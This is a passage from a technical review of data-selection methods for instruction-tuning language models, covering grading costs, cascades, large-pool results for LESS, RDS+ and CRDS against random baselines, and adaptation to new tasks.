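The weakest assumption is that all methods share the same performance ceiling, because a selected subset can beat the full pool. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on a pool of worked reasoning examples and tested it on TyDiQA. The model scored 47.5 with the whole pool, 51.4 with a random subset and 62.6 with a subset chosen by LESS. It isn't obvious that any amount of further training on the whole pool would close that gap, so LESS could be worth using here even if it saved no compute.

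The budget can also change which examples are best. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) gives its selector, CADS, the compute budget as an input. In one experiment, the budget ranged from 10,000 to 50,000 training examples, counting repeats, and CADS allocated it across a pool of 1,000 Alpaca instructions with GPT-4's responses and 9,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. It achieved lower perplexity than the rival methods at every budget, though only with GPT-2 as the target model. A small set of good examples might supply most of a short run, but a long run would repeat them so often that weaker new examples became more useful.

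### Paying a vendor to grade the pool

The cost of using a black-box scorer is measured in money rather than operations. Anthropic's cheapest current model, launched on 7 October 2026, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of its predecessor's price (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*). Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same rates and halves them for batch jobs, which return results later. OpenAI charges the same standard rates for GPT-6 Luna and, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*, also takes 50% off batch jobs.

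Suppose the grading instructions add 200 tokens to each of the million examples and each reply takes 200 tokens, including the model's reasoning. The job then has 700 million input tokens and 200 million output tokens. These are the bills at late-2026 prices:

| Grader | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Standard | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $170 | $85 |
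| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $3,400 | $1,700 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $13,600 | $6,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $17,000 | $8,500 |

The length of the reply affects the bill most. Willison notes that users can't turn off reasoning in Haiku 5.5, and if the model wrote 1,000 tokens per example, the batch bill would rise from $85 to $285. He also found that Haiku 5.5 splits the same text into about 1.25 times as many tokens as its predecessor, so token counts from another model may be too low. Anthropic gives a further discount for caching text that every request repeats, but caching the 200 tokens of instructions would save at most about $9 of the $85.

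Grading a million examples by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Using an API saves that labour only if the developer would otherwise have graded by hand, since random selection needs no reading either. Someone still has to check whether the API's grades make sense, and reading 500 graded examples at a minute each takes about eight hours.

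The JAIR survey rates black-box scorers "low" on scalability because of fees, delays and usage limits. The fees no longer justify that rating for the cheapest models. Scoring by perplexity on one's own hardware would take the 46 GPU hours estimated above, so it would cost less than $85 only if a GPU cost less than about $1.85 an hour, although efficient software could cut the hours considerably. A cheap model's grades may still not be useful. In DEITA's tests, selecting by ChatGPT's direct grades produced worse data than random selection, so a cheap modern grader would also need to be compared with random selection.

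### Spreading the cost over many runs

Scoring takes less compute per training run when several runs share the scores. LESS stores the pool's gradients and can compare them with a new query set in under a minute, so a developer who trains a separate model for each of ten tasks computes those gradients only once.

Yin and Rush calculated how many tasks must share the compute used for selection before LESS is worthwhile. On MMLU with a 7B target model, LESS matched the best results any method had achieved with the same compute when 10 tasks shared it, and beat them with 20. With a 13B target, it needed 5 tasks to match the best results and 10 to beat them. The number of tasks needed to match them was the same on BBH, but on IFEval it fell to 5 for the 7B target and 2 for the 13B.

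These figures agree well with the tenfold size ratio. For the 7B target, spreading LESS over ten tasks cuts its compute per task to 18% of an epoch. For the 13B target, five tasks cut it to 19%. On IFEval, LESS was worthwhile at larger shares, 36% and 48%. As a rough guide, LESS becomes worthwhile when its compute per task falls to about a fifth of an epoch, and on some tasks at a larger share.

The developer may instead have one task and many pools. For this case, *Let the Target Select for Itself* proposes TACS, which reuses one training path per target across all the pools. With four pools and three targets, TACS used 69% less compute for selection than LESS. On the reasoning pool, TACS scored about the same as LESS on MMLU and TyDiQA and two points lower on BBH. LESS should need less compute than TACS when many targets share a single pool.

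Reusing a selected subset requires no further selection compute. Dong and colleagues used 0.68 GPU hours to train their image-data selector and apply it to a large pool, and 0.18 to rerun the trained selector on that pool. They then trained three newer models on the same 93,700 examples. Two Qwen models reached 106.7% and 105.7% of their full-data performance, and an InternVL model reached 99.9%.

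Luo and colleagues list what a developer can keep and which changes call for a new check:

| Stored result | Can serve | Check again after |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | New tasks and models on the same pool | A new pool |
| Quality grades | New models | A new idea of quality |
| Gradients | New tasks, and sometimes a larger model | A new model, task or stage of training |
| The chosen subset | Further similar runs | A change in any of these |

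Gradients also go out of date while a model trains. In one test that Luo and colleagues describe, rankings from stored gradients still had correlations of 0.952 to 0.991 with fresh rankings after 40 training steps, but the top tenth missed 10% to 22% of the examples that fresh gradients would have selected. Recomputing gradients for only the highest-ranked 30% of examples recovered the right set.

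Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, find that methods like LESS are still mostly used as one-off filters because repeating them takes too much compute. LEAD, which Luo and colleagues also cover, instead chooses the next batch of examples using the losses that training already produces, so it needs no separate pass over the pool.

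### Cascades

A cascade runs cheap filters first, so that the expensive scorer sees only what they leave. For the million examples and the 7B target, it might look like this:

| Stage | Examples processed | Operations | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings from a 220M model | 1,000,000 | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 400,000 |
| Perplexity from a 0.7B model | 400,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 150,000 |
| Gradients from the 7B model | 150,000 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 100,000 |
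| Training | 100,000 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | |

Selection takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 17% of the compute for a full epoch, whereas computing gradients for the whole pool would take 100%. The gradient stage still accounts for 86% of the operations used in selection, so the number of examples that reach it matters far more than the compute used by the filters before it. Selection and training together use as much compute as training on about 274,000 random examples.

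Filtering before gradient scoring saves compute but discards some examples that the gradient scorer would have chosen. If the first filter keeps 80% of those examples and the second keeps 85% of what is left, only 68% reach the scorer. It must then fill the other 32,000 of its 100,000 places with examples it ranks lower. The scorer also has little influence on the final selection, since it rejects only a third of what it receives.

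Yin and Rush found that BM25 and embeddings selected very similar data, while LESS's selection had the least in common with the other methods'. Starting with a strict similarity filter would therefore probably remove many of the examples that make LESS worth running. It is safer to start by removing near-copies and broken text, which should be of no use to any later stage. Luo and colleagues report that in pretraining, one such method, D4, reduced the training needed to reach a given perplexity by about 4,300 GPU hours and used 888 GPU hours to compute embeddings.

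The same approach lowers API bills. Having Claude Fable 5.2 grade the whole pool in batch mode would cost $6,800. If Haiku 5.5 graded everything first and Fable graded only the best 100,000, the two stages would cost $85 and $680. Haiku's grades would need enough distinct levels to separate the top tenth of the pool from the rest, and ChatGPT's half-point grades for Alpaca had too few levels to do this.

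Another option is to run the expensive scorer on a sample and train a cheaper model to imitate it, as DEITA does. Lyu and colleagues suggest this for pools too large to grade in full, with one small student model for an example's capabilities and another for its style. At the prices above, 50,000 grades from Fable would cost $340, and a student with 500 million parameters could score the million examples in 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. *RICo* also trains a classifier on a scored sample, but builds it from the target model. With a 7B target, each pass over the pool would still take 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, as many as scoring by perplexity.

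## Does selection still beat random choice when the pool holds millions of examples?

Most of the selectors covered so far became known for their results on pools the size of Alpaca or a few times larger. A pool of millions contains more good examples, but also more of the faulty ones that a selector overrates. Suppose a selector keeps the 10,000 highest-scoring examples, but its score wrongly puts one in every thousand examples in the pool at the very top. With a pool of 50,000, only 50 of the selected examples would be mistakes, but with a pool of ten million, all 10,000 would be.

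### Ten thousand examples from a million

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (by Xia and colleagues, not the team behind LESS) tested six selectors on two large pools. OpenHermes-2.5 has over a million examples from 16 sources, most of them written by models. WildChat has a million real conversations with ChatGPT, and the team used the roughly 440,000 in English. Each selector picked 10,000 examples, and the team also drew five random sets of the same size. They trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on each set for three passes, then averaged scores for reasoning, school maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. A program can check the answers to all of these tests, so a judge's preference for long answers can't distort the results.

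| Selector | OpenHermes, Llama-3 | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama-3 | WildChat, Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, mean of five | 53.0 | 58.1 | 53.4 | 59.2 |
| Random, worst and best | 51.6, 54.0 | 57.0, 59.3 | 52.8, 54.4 | 58.5, 59.6 |
| LESS | 50.8 | 55.5 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 57.4 |
| SelectIT | 51.8 | 58.0 | 51.2 | 58.7 |
| Highest loss | 47.6 | 54.0 | 54.1 | 60.4 |
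| DiverseEvol | 53.5 | 59.6 | 52.1 | 59.7 |
| ZIP | 52.9 | 58.8 | 54.6 | 60.5 |
| Longest in each cluster | 56.2 | 58.2 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| Whole pool | 57.2 | 59.7 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

The six selectors other than the length filter have 24 results between them. Ten are below the worst random draw, nine are within the random range, and five are above the best random draw. DiverseEvol and ZIP, which both select for variety, account for four of those five.

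Xia and colleagues also ran a significance test for each selector, and no p-value fell below 0.30. But the test had little chance of detecting a difference. It seems to compare the scores from all the benchmarks at once, and these range from about 30 to over 80, so the variation between benchmarks hides the much smaller differences between selectors. Comparing average scores wouldn't have helped much, because with one training run per selector and five random draws, a selector no better than random would still beat all five draws one time in six. The results are good evidence that several well-known selectors do worse than random choice on these pools, but much weaker evidence that ZIP does no better than random.

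The team also had to change some of the selectors. LESS normally selects data for a particular task, but they gave it 1,000 random examples from each pool as its query set, so it had no specific target. For Llama-3, SelectIT used one scoring model instead of several. DiverseEvol compares every example with every other, which for a million examples means 10¹² distances, or about four terabytes at four bytes each. To avoid this, they picked all the examples for each round at once, which makes it easier for near-copies to be selected together.

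Spreading the choices across topics recovered some of the lost performance. When the team sorted OpenHermes into clusters and took the examples with the highest loss from each, the average score rose from 47.6 to 52.5 for Llama-3 and from 54.0 to 57.2 for Qwen2. Clustering changed the scores of LESS and SelectIT by less than a point, while IFD gained 2.4 points with Llama-3 but lost 0.5 with Qwen2. None of these combinations reached the mean of the random draws. Xia and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quality in large mixed pools, although a random subset already has most of that diversity.

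The study recommends length as the most consistent filter, again taking the longest examples from each cluster. With 10,000 examples, this beat the best random sample for Llama-3 by 2.2 points on OpenHermes and 1.2 on WildChat, but made no clear difference for Qwen2. With 50,000 examples, Llama-3 still beat the best random sample on WildChat (55.13 against 54.40) but not on OpenHermes (55.35 against 55.62). As with other length filters, some of the gain may come from training on more tokens.

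Some selectors were too slow or needed too much memory to test. Nuggets would have taken more than 2,000 hours on 40 GPUs, and Dataset Quantization needed over a terabyte of memory. ZIP took about a week to choose 50,000 examples.

Xia and colleagues also left out every selector that relies on a stronger outside model, such as AlpaGasus and DEITA, because grading the pools would have cost too much. Cost is no longer a good reason to leave them out if the cheapest current models do the grading.

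### RDS+ and a pool of 5.8 million

Some developers start with more than a million examples. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt two open training mixes, Tulu 2 and Tulu 3, from their sources without the original downsampling, which gave pools of 5.8 million and 4.8 million examples. The larger pool is unbalanced, with 4.1 million examples from a single source, Open Orca.

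Their best selector, RDS+, compares a language model's internal states. RDS stands for representation-based data similarity. The model reads each example, and RDS+ averages the hidden states from its last layer, giving more weight to later tokens. For an example with L tokens and hidden states h₁ to h_L, the embedding is

> embedding = Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ, where wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L)

With three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Each hidden state reflects only its own token and the ones before it, so later states carry more information about the whole text. RDS+ then measures the cosine similarity between each pool example and each query example, and cycles through the query examples, adding the closest unused pool example for each.

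The weighting helps a little. In a test with 200,000 examples, RDS+ averaged 46.4, compared with 45.8 for a plain average of the hidden states and 45.4 for the last token's state alone. Using only the responses gave 45.1 and using only the instructions gave 43.2, so the responses seem more informative.

Ivison and colleagues tested whether selectors improve when they have more examples to choose from. Each selector picked 10,000 examples for tuning Llama-2-7B, once from a random sample of 200,000 and once from all 5.8 million. They then scored the tuned models on seven tests, covering knowledge, school maths, hard reasoning, multilingual questions, coding, reading comprehension (SQuAD) and open-ended chat (AlpacaEval). Selectors with a query set chose separate data for each test, so their average scores come from seven specialised models. "Balanced" random selection draws equally from every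 source until the small sources run out.

| Selector | Uses a query set? | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | Yes | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| LESS | Yes | 44.2 | Too costly to run |
| NV-Embed embeddings | Yes | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| GTR embeddings | Yes | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Balanced random | No | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Plain random | No | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Middling perplexity | No | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | No | 38.7 | 35.8 |
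| Highest perplexity | No | 34.2 | 30.4 |

Only RDS+ and the small embedding model GTR improved with the larger pool. LESS came second on the small pool, but running it on the large one would have required computing gradients for 5.8 million examples at three checkpoints.

Part of the improvement comes from AlpacaEval, where the win rates aren't corrected for length. Without that test, GTR gains only 0.5 points from the larger pool and RDS+ gains 2.9. Most of RDS+'s remaining gain comes from school maths, where its score rose from 20.9 to 33.9. Maths examples are probably a small part of a pool dominated by Open Orca, so a selector that targets them should benefit from a larger pool.

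IFD's average was poor because it mostly chose conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of user chats with ChatGPT. Training on these chats suits AlpacaEval, where IFD had the best score of any selector on the smaller pool. But SQuAD compares the model's text with a short reference answer, so a chatty answer scores badly even when it is right. IFD scored 46.6 on SQuAD, while random selection scored 83.6.

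The comparison favours RDS+ because its query sets come from the same benchmarks as the test questions, whereas IFD and perplexity use no information about the target task. Given eight maths examples, for instance, RDS+ can favour training data with worked solutions that end in a number, the format the test requires. The gap between RDS+ and the other two methods therefore reflects the value of knowing the target task as well as the quality of the scoring.

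### One model for seven tasks

Most developers want one model that can do many things, and choosing data for such a model is harder for a targeted selector. Ivison and colleagues had each selector choose a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tests, matching the size of the original Tulu 2 mix. RDS+ averaged 50.9, compared with 49.5 for the Tulu 2 mix, which people had put together, 48.0 for GTR and 47.5 for balanced random selection. Every other selector did worse than balanced random, including IFD at 35.7. RDS+ beat random selection by 3.4 points, and more than half of that lead came from school maths. With seven specialised models, its lead had been 9.4 points.

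The performance of RDS+ depends heavily on its query set. When prompts from WildChat replaced the benchmark examples, RDS+ averaged 47.8, about the same as balanced random selection. With prompts from Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests to chatbots, it averaged 50.4. The paper interprets this as a sign that a good general query set can replace examples of the target tasks. However, the Arena Hard prompts did worse than random selection on the Tulu 3 pool. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 67.3 with 939,000 examples chosen using those prompts, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection and 76.1 for RDS+ with benchmark queries.

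Ivison and colleagues report the mean of three runs for random selection but a single run for almost everything else. Results vary enough between training runs that the 1.4-point lead on Tulu 3 could be chance, though a lead of 9.4 points is too large to be.

RDS+ beat balanced random selection at every size tested, up to 2.5 million examples. It matched training on the whole pool with 326,000 examples and beat it with more than a million. With the compute for scoring included, RDS+ became worthwhile at about 326,000 examples. By the study's formulas, embedding the pool takes as much compute as training on 1.9 million random examples, so the 326,000 selected examples have to beat about 2.3 million random ones. The formulas seem to count two forward passes for each pool example where one should be enough. If so, the selected examples only have to beat about 1.3 million random ones, and selection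 could be worthwhile at smaller budgets.

A smaller scoring model would reduce the compute further. In a separate test on a balanced pool of 100,000 examples, the team used eight models as selectors and trained eight target models on each selector's choices. Llama-2-7B gave the highest average score across the targets, 63.0, compared with 62.4 for Llama-2-70B and 61.9 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Larger selectors brought no clear benefit, and neither did matching the selector to the target.

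### Is random choice good because it covers the pool?

Random selection is a surprisingly strong rival for something that ignores the data altogether. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, argue that this is because a random subset resembles the pool, while a selector that looks for difficult examples takes too many from a few regions. They compared random selection with five measures of difficulty:

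- Perplexity is the target model's perplexity on the response.
- Confidence is the average probability that the model gives the response over several training passes, with low values counting as difficult.
- Variability is the standard deviation of that probability from pass to pass.
- Variance of gradients (VoG) measures how much the model's gradients with respect to the input change during training.
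- Pointwise V-usable information (PVI) measures how much the input helps to predict the response, by comparing a model trained on normal examples with one trained on blank inputs. It resembles IFD.

All of these except perplexity require training on the whole dataset before selection begins, and PVI requires training on it twice. They would therefore save no compute unless the developer reused the scores.

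Pandia and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B on between 1% and 75% of three multiple-choice datasets about everyday situations. Random selection was usually as good as the five difficulty scores and often better. VoG had the best average of the five. The score that worked best depended on the dataset but was the same for both models.

To measure coverage, they embedded every example with the untuned target model and sorted the embeddings into clusters. P(j) is the share of the pool in cluster j, and Q(j) is the share of the chosen subset in that cluster. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares both sets of shares with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

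> JSD = ½ Σⱼ P(j) log(P(j)/M(j)) + ½ Σⱼ Q(j) log(Q(j)/M(j))

It is 0 when the subset has the same proportions as the pool, and rises as they move apart. Suppose half of a pool is about cooking and half about tax. A random subset might be 52% cooking and 48% tax, which gives a JSD of about 0.0002 with natural logarithms. If a difficulty score prefers cooking questions and chooses 90% from that half, then M is (0.7, 0.3) and the JSD is

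> ½ [0.5 log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.3)] + ½ [0.9 log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3)] ≈ 0.10

The result depends on the number of clusters, so they averaged it over many different numbers and ten random starts.

Random subsets diverged less from the pool than subsets chosen by difficulty in every case. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so subsets that were less like the pool tended to produce worse models.

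These correlations probably overstate the effect of coverage, because they combine subsets of different sizes. A subset with 75% of the pool has to look quite like the pool, and it should also train a better model because it is larger, so size alone could produce a strong negative correlation. Comparing selectors at one fixed size would be a better test. Pandia and colleagues say they haven't shown that coverage is the cause.

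They also built a selector that uses coverage directly. It divides the pool into as many clusters as the budget allows examples, then takes one random example from each. On the three question sets, it performed about as well as random selection and improved more steadily as the budget grew. Taking the example with the highest perplexity from each cluster instead did not help, and it hurt performance somewhat at small budgets.

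The clearest gain came on the Tulu 3 mix, which has many more kinds of examples. The table shows OLMo-2-7B's average over MMLU, BBH and HumanEval.

| Selector | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.4 | 48.8 | 47.1 | 49.3 | 49.1 |
| Coverage | 46.9 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| VoG | 45.7 | 46.7 | 46.2 | 46.3 | 47.3 |
| Highest perplexity | 26.5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

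Coverage beat random selection at four of the five sizes, with an average lead of 0.7 points. On MMLU, it won all five comparisons. The coding results are too noisy to add much evidence, since the score for random selection fell from 36.5 to 31.1 when the amount of data doubled. Training on all the data gave an average of 52.2, better than any subset, entirely because of its coding score.

This experiment used only 50,000 examples from Tulu 3, so 1% is 500 examples. The results support selecting for coverage when the budget is small and the data is mixed, but they don't show whether this works on a pool of millions. It also isn't clear that the selector works by choosing a subset that resembles the pool. It takes as many examples from a cluster of ten as from a cluster of 500, so it over-represents rare kinds of example, much as S2L and balanced random selection do. That may be why it beats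 plain random selection.

### Recent claims of success at scale

Several selectors from 2026 have beaten random choice, but the pools described as "large scale" are often small by the standards of earlier studies. *InstructDiff* (2026), which selects by changes in a model's entropy, describes its largest test as large-scale selection. Training on the 10,000 maths examples it chose from a pool of 100,000 gave a score of 29.8, compared with 27.9 for random selection, 27.5 for Superfiltering and 27.2 for the whole pool.

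*Let the Target Select for Itself* has better controls, with a query set and three random seeds for each result. On its pool of worked reasoning examples, TACS beat random selection by 10.7 points on TyDiQA, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.8, which is convincing evidence of a real gain. The lead was 1.3 points on MMLU, and there was none on BBH. The four pools come from the same sources as the LESS pool, so they also hold far fewer than millions of examples.

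Answer Divergence did well over five training runs, but Li and colleagues chose 10,000 examples from modest pools. Wu and colleagues ran their recipe search on a pool of 90,000. They repeated it three times with Qwen2.5-1.5B and scored 42.2, 42.3 and 41.7, compared with 40.5 for the best rival. The repeats make a lucky search less likely, but each search could evaluate up to 15 trained models and keep the best. A random baseline with the same advantage would keep the best of 15 random draws. If the scores of those draws had a standard deviation of one point, the best would average about 1.7 points above the mean, which is more than the search's lead of 1.5.

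*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found no clear advantage for selection over random choice. The researchers rated 62,562 reasoning examples for how well structured the reasoning was and kept the top 15,607. They had predicted that this subset would beat a random one of the same size by more than two points. The selected subset scored 69.5 and the random one 69.0, a difference well within the noise, and the full set also scored 69.5. Without this random control, an earlier comparison had suggested that smaller datasets were better, but its datasets differed in corpus version as well as size.

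### CRDS: two million examples and a stronger base model

*On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (Shu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a pool of millions of examples. Its selector, CRDS (compressed representation data selection), builds on RDS+ and tries to improve its embeddings.

They first kept only the sign of each number in the pool's embeddings, discarding most of the information. Selection for a school maths test worked just as well, scoring 87.7 compared with 87.6 with the full embeddings. They concluded that the embeddings contain a lot of redundant information and developed two ways to use the space better.

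CRDS-R draws on more of the model by taking the hidden states from the last 18 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. It shortens each by random projection, as LESS does with gradients, and joins the results into one embedding about as long as the original.

CRDS-W whitens the embeddings from Llama-2-7B. Embeddings from language models tend to share a large common component, which makes unrelated texts look similar. For example, if the mean embedding in a pool is (10, 0), the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. Subtracting the mean removes the shared component and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. Whitening subtracts the mean, then rotates and rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated. CRDS-W keeps only the 512 or 1,024 directions in which the original embeddings vary most.

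Neither variant adds much to the running time of RDS+. On a pool of 1.47 million examples, CRDS-R took 4% longer than RDS+, and fitting the whitening step took 12 minutes for 512 directions and 25 minutes for 1,024.

Shu and colleagues selected subsets of 70,000 and 100,000 examples from the two million used to tune Ling-mini-2.0, a 16-billion-parameter model. The table gives averages over school maths, MMLU, coding and BBH, and each result is based on five runs. For CRDS-W, the researchers tried two embedding sizes and reported the better result on each test. The last two rows keep the embedding size fixed across tests.

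| Selector | 70,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool (2 million) | 83.25 | 83.25 |
| Random | 82.58 | 82.55 |
| Longest responses | 74.24 | 74.53 |
| RDS+ | 82.60 | 82.28 |
| CRDS-R | 83.26 | 83.31 |
| CRDS-W, better size for each test | 83.96 | 83.86 |
| CRDS-W, 512 directions | 83.27 | 82.00 |
| CRDS-W, 1,024 directions | 82.97 | 83.16 |

CRDS-W's reported leads over random selection, 1.4 and 1.3 points, use the better size for each test. With a fixed size, it leads by 0.4 to 0.7 points in three cases and loses by about half a point in the fourth. The fixed-size results are a fairer estimate because a developer can't pick the better size for each test without knowing the test results. The paper gives no standard deviations for these averages, although Shu and colleagues mention that training was unstable and the results fluctuated noticeably. CRDS-R's lead of about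 0.7 points is more believable because it uses one setting throughout, but Shu and colleagues chose that setting partly from results on two of the same tests.

RDS+ did no better than random selection here, even though it had a query set for each test. The same thing happened with 40,000 examples chosen from the finished Tulu 3 mix for Qwen2.5-7B, where RDS+ averaged 67.7, random selection 67.6 and CRDS-R 69.7. Choosing the longest responses gave the best score, 73.6, although it had given by far the worst on Ling-mini-2.0. A filter whose results can vary this much between settings needs to be tested on the developer's own model and data.

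Differences between the pools may explain why RDS+ had helped so much more in the earlier experiments. Ivison and colleagues had restored everything that Tulu's developers had cut, so a selector could gain a lot by avoiding that data. The Ling data and the finished Tulu 3 mix had already been selected by source. The Ling model also scored over 90 on school maths with random data, which left little room for improvement, whereas Llama-2-7B had scored under 20. If this explanation is right, targeted selection is most useful on a raw pool with a base model that is weak at the target task.

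### Effectiveness and scalability in the survey

In the JAIR survey, Wang and colleagues conclude that published selectors outperform random sampling and selection by length. The experiments behind that conclusion mostly used Alpaca or a few thousand examples from a larger mixture. The survey rates the effectiveness of trained selectors as "high", but that rating doesn't hold for large pools. IFD, one such selector, did worse than the average random subset in every 10,000-example comparison by Xia and colleagues, and worse than both kinds of random selection in every comparison by Ivison and colleagues. Trained selectors would suit a rating of "variable", which the survey gives to indicator filters.

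Having a query set predicts a selector's success better than which of the four kinds it belongs to. RDS+, which uses a large model, and GTR, which uses a small one, both beat random selection when they had examples of the target tasks. RDS+ lost its advantage when the queries came from WildChat. The results on the Ling pool show that a query set isn't enough by itself, but selectors without one have rarely beaten random choice by a margin that repeated runs would support.

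The scalability ratings are assigned by kind of selector, but the amount of compute depends more on the procedure. Wang and colleagues rate indicator filters "high", which fits token counting but not Dataset Quantization, one of their own examples, which needed an impractical amount of memory at a million examples. The "low" rating for trained selectors fits LESS and Nuggets, but RDS+, which also uses a large model's internal states, needs only one forward pass per example and no training. Ivison and colleagues embedded the 4.8 million examples of the Tulu 3 pool in 87 GPU-hours, while training on their largest selected set took about 500.

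The survey rates black-box scorers "high" for effectiveness, but that rating hasn't been tested on pools of millions. DEITA and DS2 beat random selection on pools of about 300,000 examples, but none of the experiments on larger pools included a commercial grader. A fair test would give the grader a description of the target tasks, since RDS+ receives examples of them, and compare its choices with several random draws balanced by source.

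## How well do selectors adapt to a new task, domain or language?

A user can adapt a selector to a new task by supplying a query set, rewriting a grader's prompt, or retraining the selector.

| Way to adapt | Selectors that allow it | What the user supplies | What has to run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| New query set | BM25, embedding similarity, RDS+, LESS, Nuggets | Examples of the task, from eight to about a thousand | For most, only the comparison with stored embeddings or gradients; for Nuggets, everything |
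| New grading prompt | AlpaGasus, DS2 | A description of a good example, and someone who can check the grades | Grading of the whole pool |
| Retraining | CaR's grader, DEITA's scorers, InstructMining's weights | Expert edits, new rankings or trial fine-tuning runs | Training, then scoring of the pool |

The JAIR survey rates indicator filters "low" on adaptability, but one of them, BM25, adapts as soon as the user has a query set.

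A new prompt is the easiest option for someone with no examples, since it needs only a description. But the experiments with AlpaGasus, DEITA and DS2 used general-purpose prompts, so they don't show how well a prompt written for tax advice would work. There is much more evidence about query sets.

### Representations and picking rules

A selector with a query set has two parts. A representation turns each example into a list of numbers, so the selector can measure how similar a candidate is to a query. A picking rule then uses those similarities to choose the subset. Published methods often differ in both. LESS compared gradients and took 13,533 examples from one pool, while RDS+ compared hidden states and took 10,000 from another pool by a different rule, so readers can't tell from the published scores whether the representation or the picking rule made the difference.

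*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* tests the representation and the picking rule separately. It compares three representations (LESS gradients, RDS+ hidden states and embeddings from the small model GTR) and several picking rules. This invented table of similarities helps to explain the rules, assuming a budget of three examples.

| Candidate | Query 1 | Query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 |
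| B | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.25 | 0.50 |

- **Round-robin** goes through the queries in turn and takes the closest unused candidate for each. It takes A for query 1, D for query 2, and then B for query 1.
- **Doubly greedy** scores each candidate by its highest similarity to any query and takes the top scores. It takes A, B and C, which leaves nothing chosen for query 2.
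- **The nearest-neighbour rule** splits one unit of weight equally among each query's K closest candidates and takes those with the most weight. With K = 3, B is among the closest for both queries and gets 2/3, while the others get 1/3 each. A variant gives less weight to candidates that have many near-copies.
- **Optimal transport** treats each query as a pile of sand to spread over the candidates. It finds the plan that moves the sand the shortest total distance, with a smoothing term that stops each pile from going to a single candidate, and takes the candidates that receive the most. The study uses an "unbalanced" version, in which irrelevant candidates can receive almost nothing.

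### Does closeness to the query set predict results?

One study used a pool of about 198,000 examples from Tulu 2 and five target tasks: hard reasoning (BBH), coding, school maths (GSM8K), multilingual questions (TyDiQA) and MMLU-Pro. Each task had a query set of between 8 and 81 examples. For each representation, the study used round-robin to order the pool from closest to the query set to farthest, and cut it into ten equal slices. It then trained Llama-2-7B on the first 500 examples from each slice. If closeness measures usefulness, the loss on the query set should rise from the first slice to the last.

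When distance from the query set was measured with gradients, query loss rose consistently with distance on every task. With RDS+ and the small-model embeddings, the link was weak or inconsistent, and the farthest slice sometimes gave the lowest loss. LESS uses gradients to predict query loss, so its advantage here is expected, but the result also shows that its many approximations work with very small query sets.

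Closeness was linked less strongly to test scores than to query loss. When closeness was measured with gradients, training on closer slices tended to give higher test scores on four of the five tasks. Yet on four tasks, the slice closest by small-model embeddings gave a better test score than the slice closest by gradients, despite a much higher query loss. One likely reason is that the loss depends on every token of a reference response, while most of these tests check only the final answer.

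The team also divided the closest tenth of the pool into ten smaller slices. Gradient distance still predicted query loss, but test scores were similar across the slices. Many subsets of the closest tenth therefore seem to work about equally well, so a very precise ranking may not be worth much extra compute.

### Larger budgets and other pools

The next experiment used selection budgets from 500 to 10,000 examples and three random training seeds. With round-robin selection, LESS had the lowest query loss at every budget and the best test scores on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, while RDS+ scored best on school maths. Random selection often fell behind at small budgets but became more competitive at larger ones, especially on coding.

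The best picking rule also changed with the budget. With gradient representations, round-robin tended to do best on small budgets, while optimal transport and the nearest-neighbour variant did better on larger ones. The doubly greedy rule, a version of which LESS originally used, did badly on three of the five tasks. A developer who already has LESS gradients may therefore get better results from them by switching to round-robin.

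The paper offers a theorem to explain why the gains shrink. It puts an upper limit on how far random selection can fall behind the subset closest to the query set. For a budget of B examples and a representation with d dimensions, the main part of the limit that depends on the budget is proportional to

> B^(−1/d)

LESS vectors have 8,192 dimensions, so raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 shrinks this term by only about 0.04%. That is too little to explain the observed change, unless the gradients vary in far fewer dimensions. The theorem also assumes a convex loss, which language models don't have. A simpler explanation is that a larger budget uses up the most useful examples, so the selector has to take less relevant ones.

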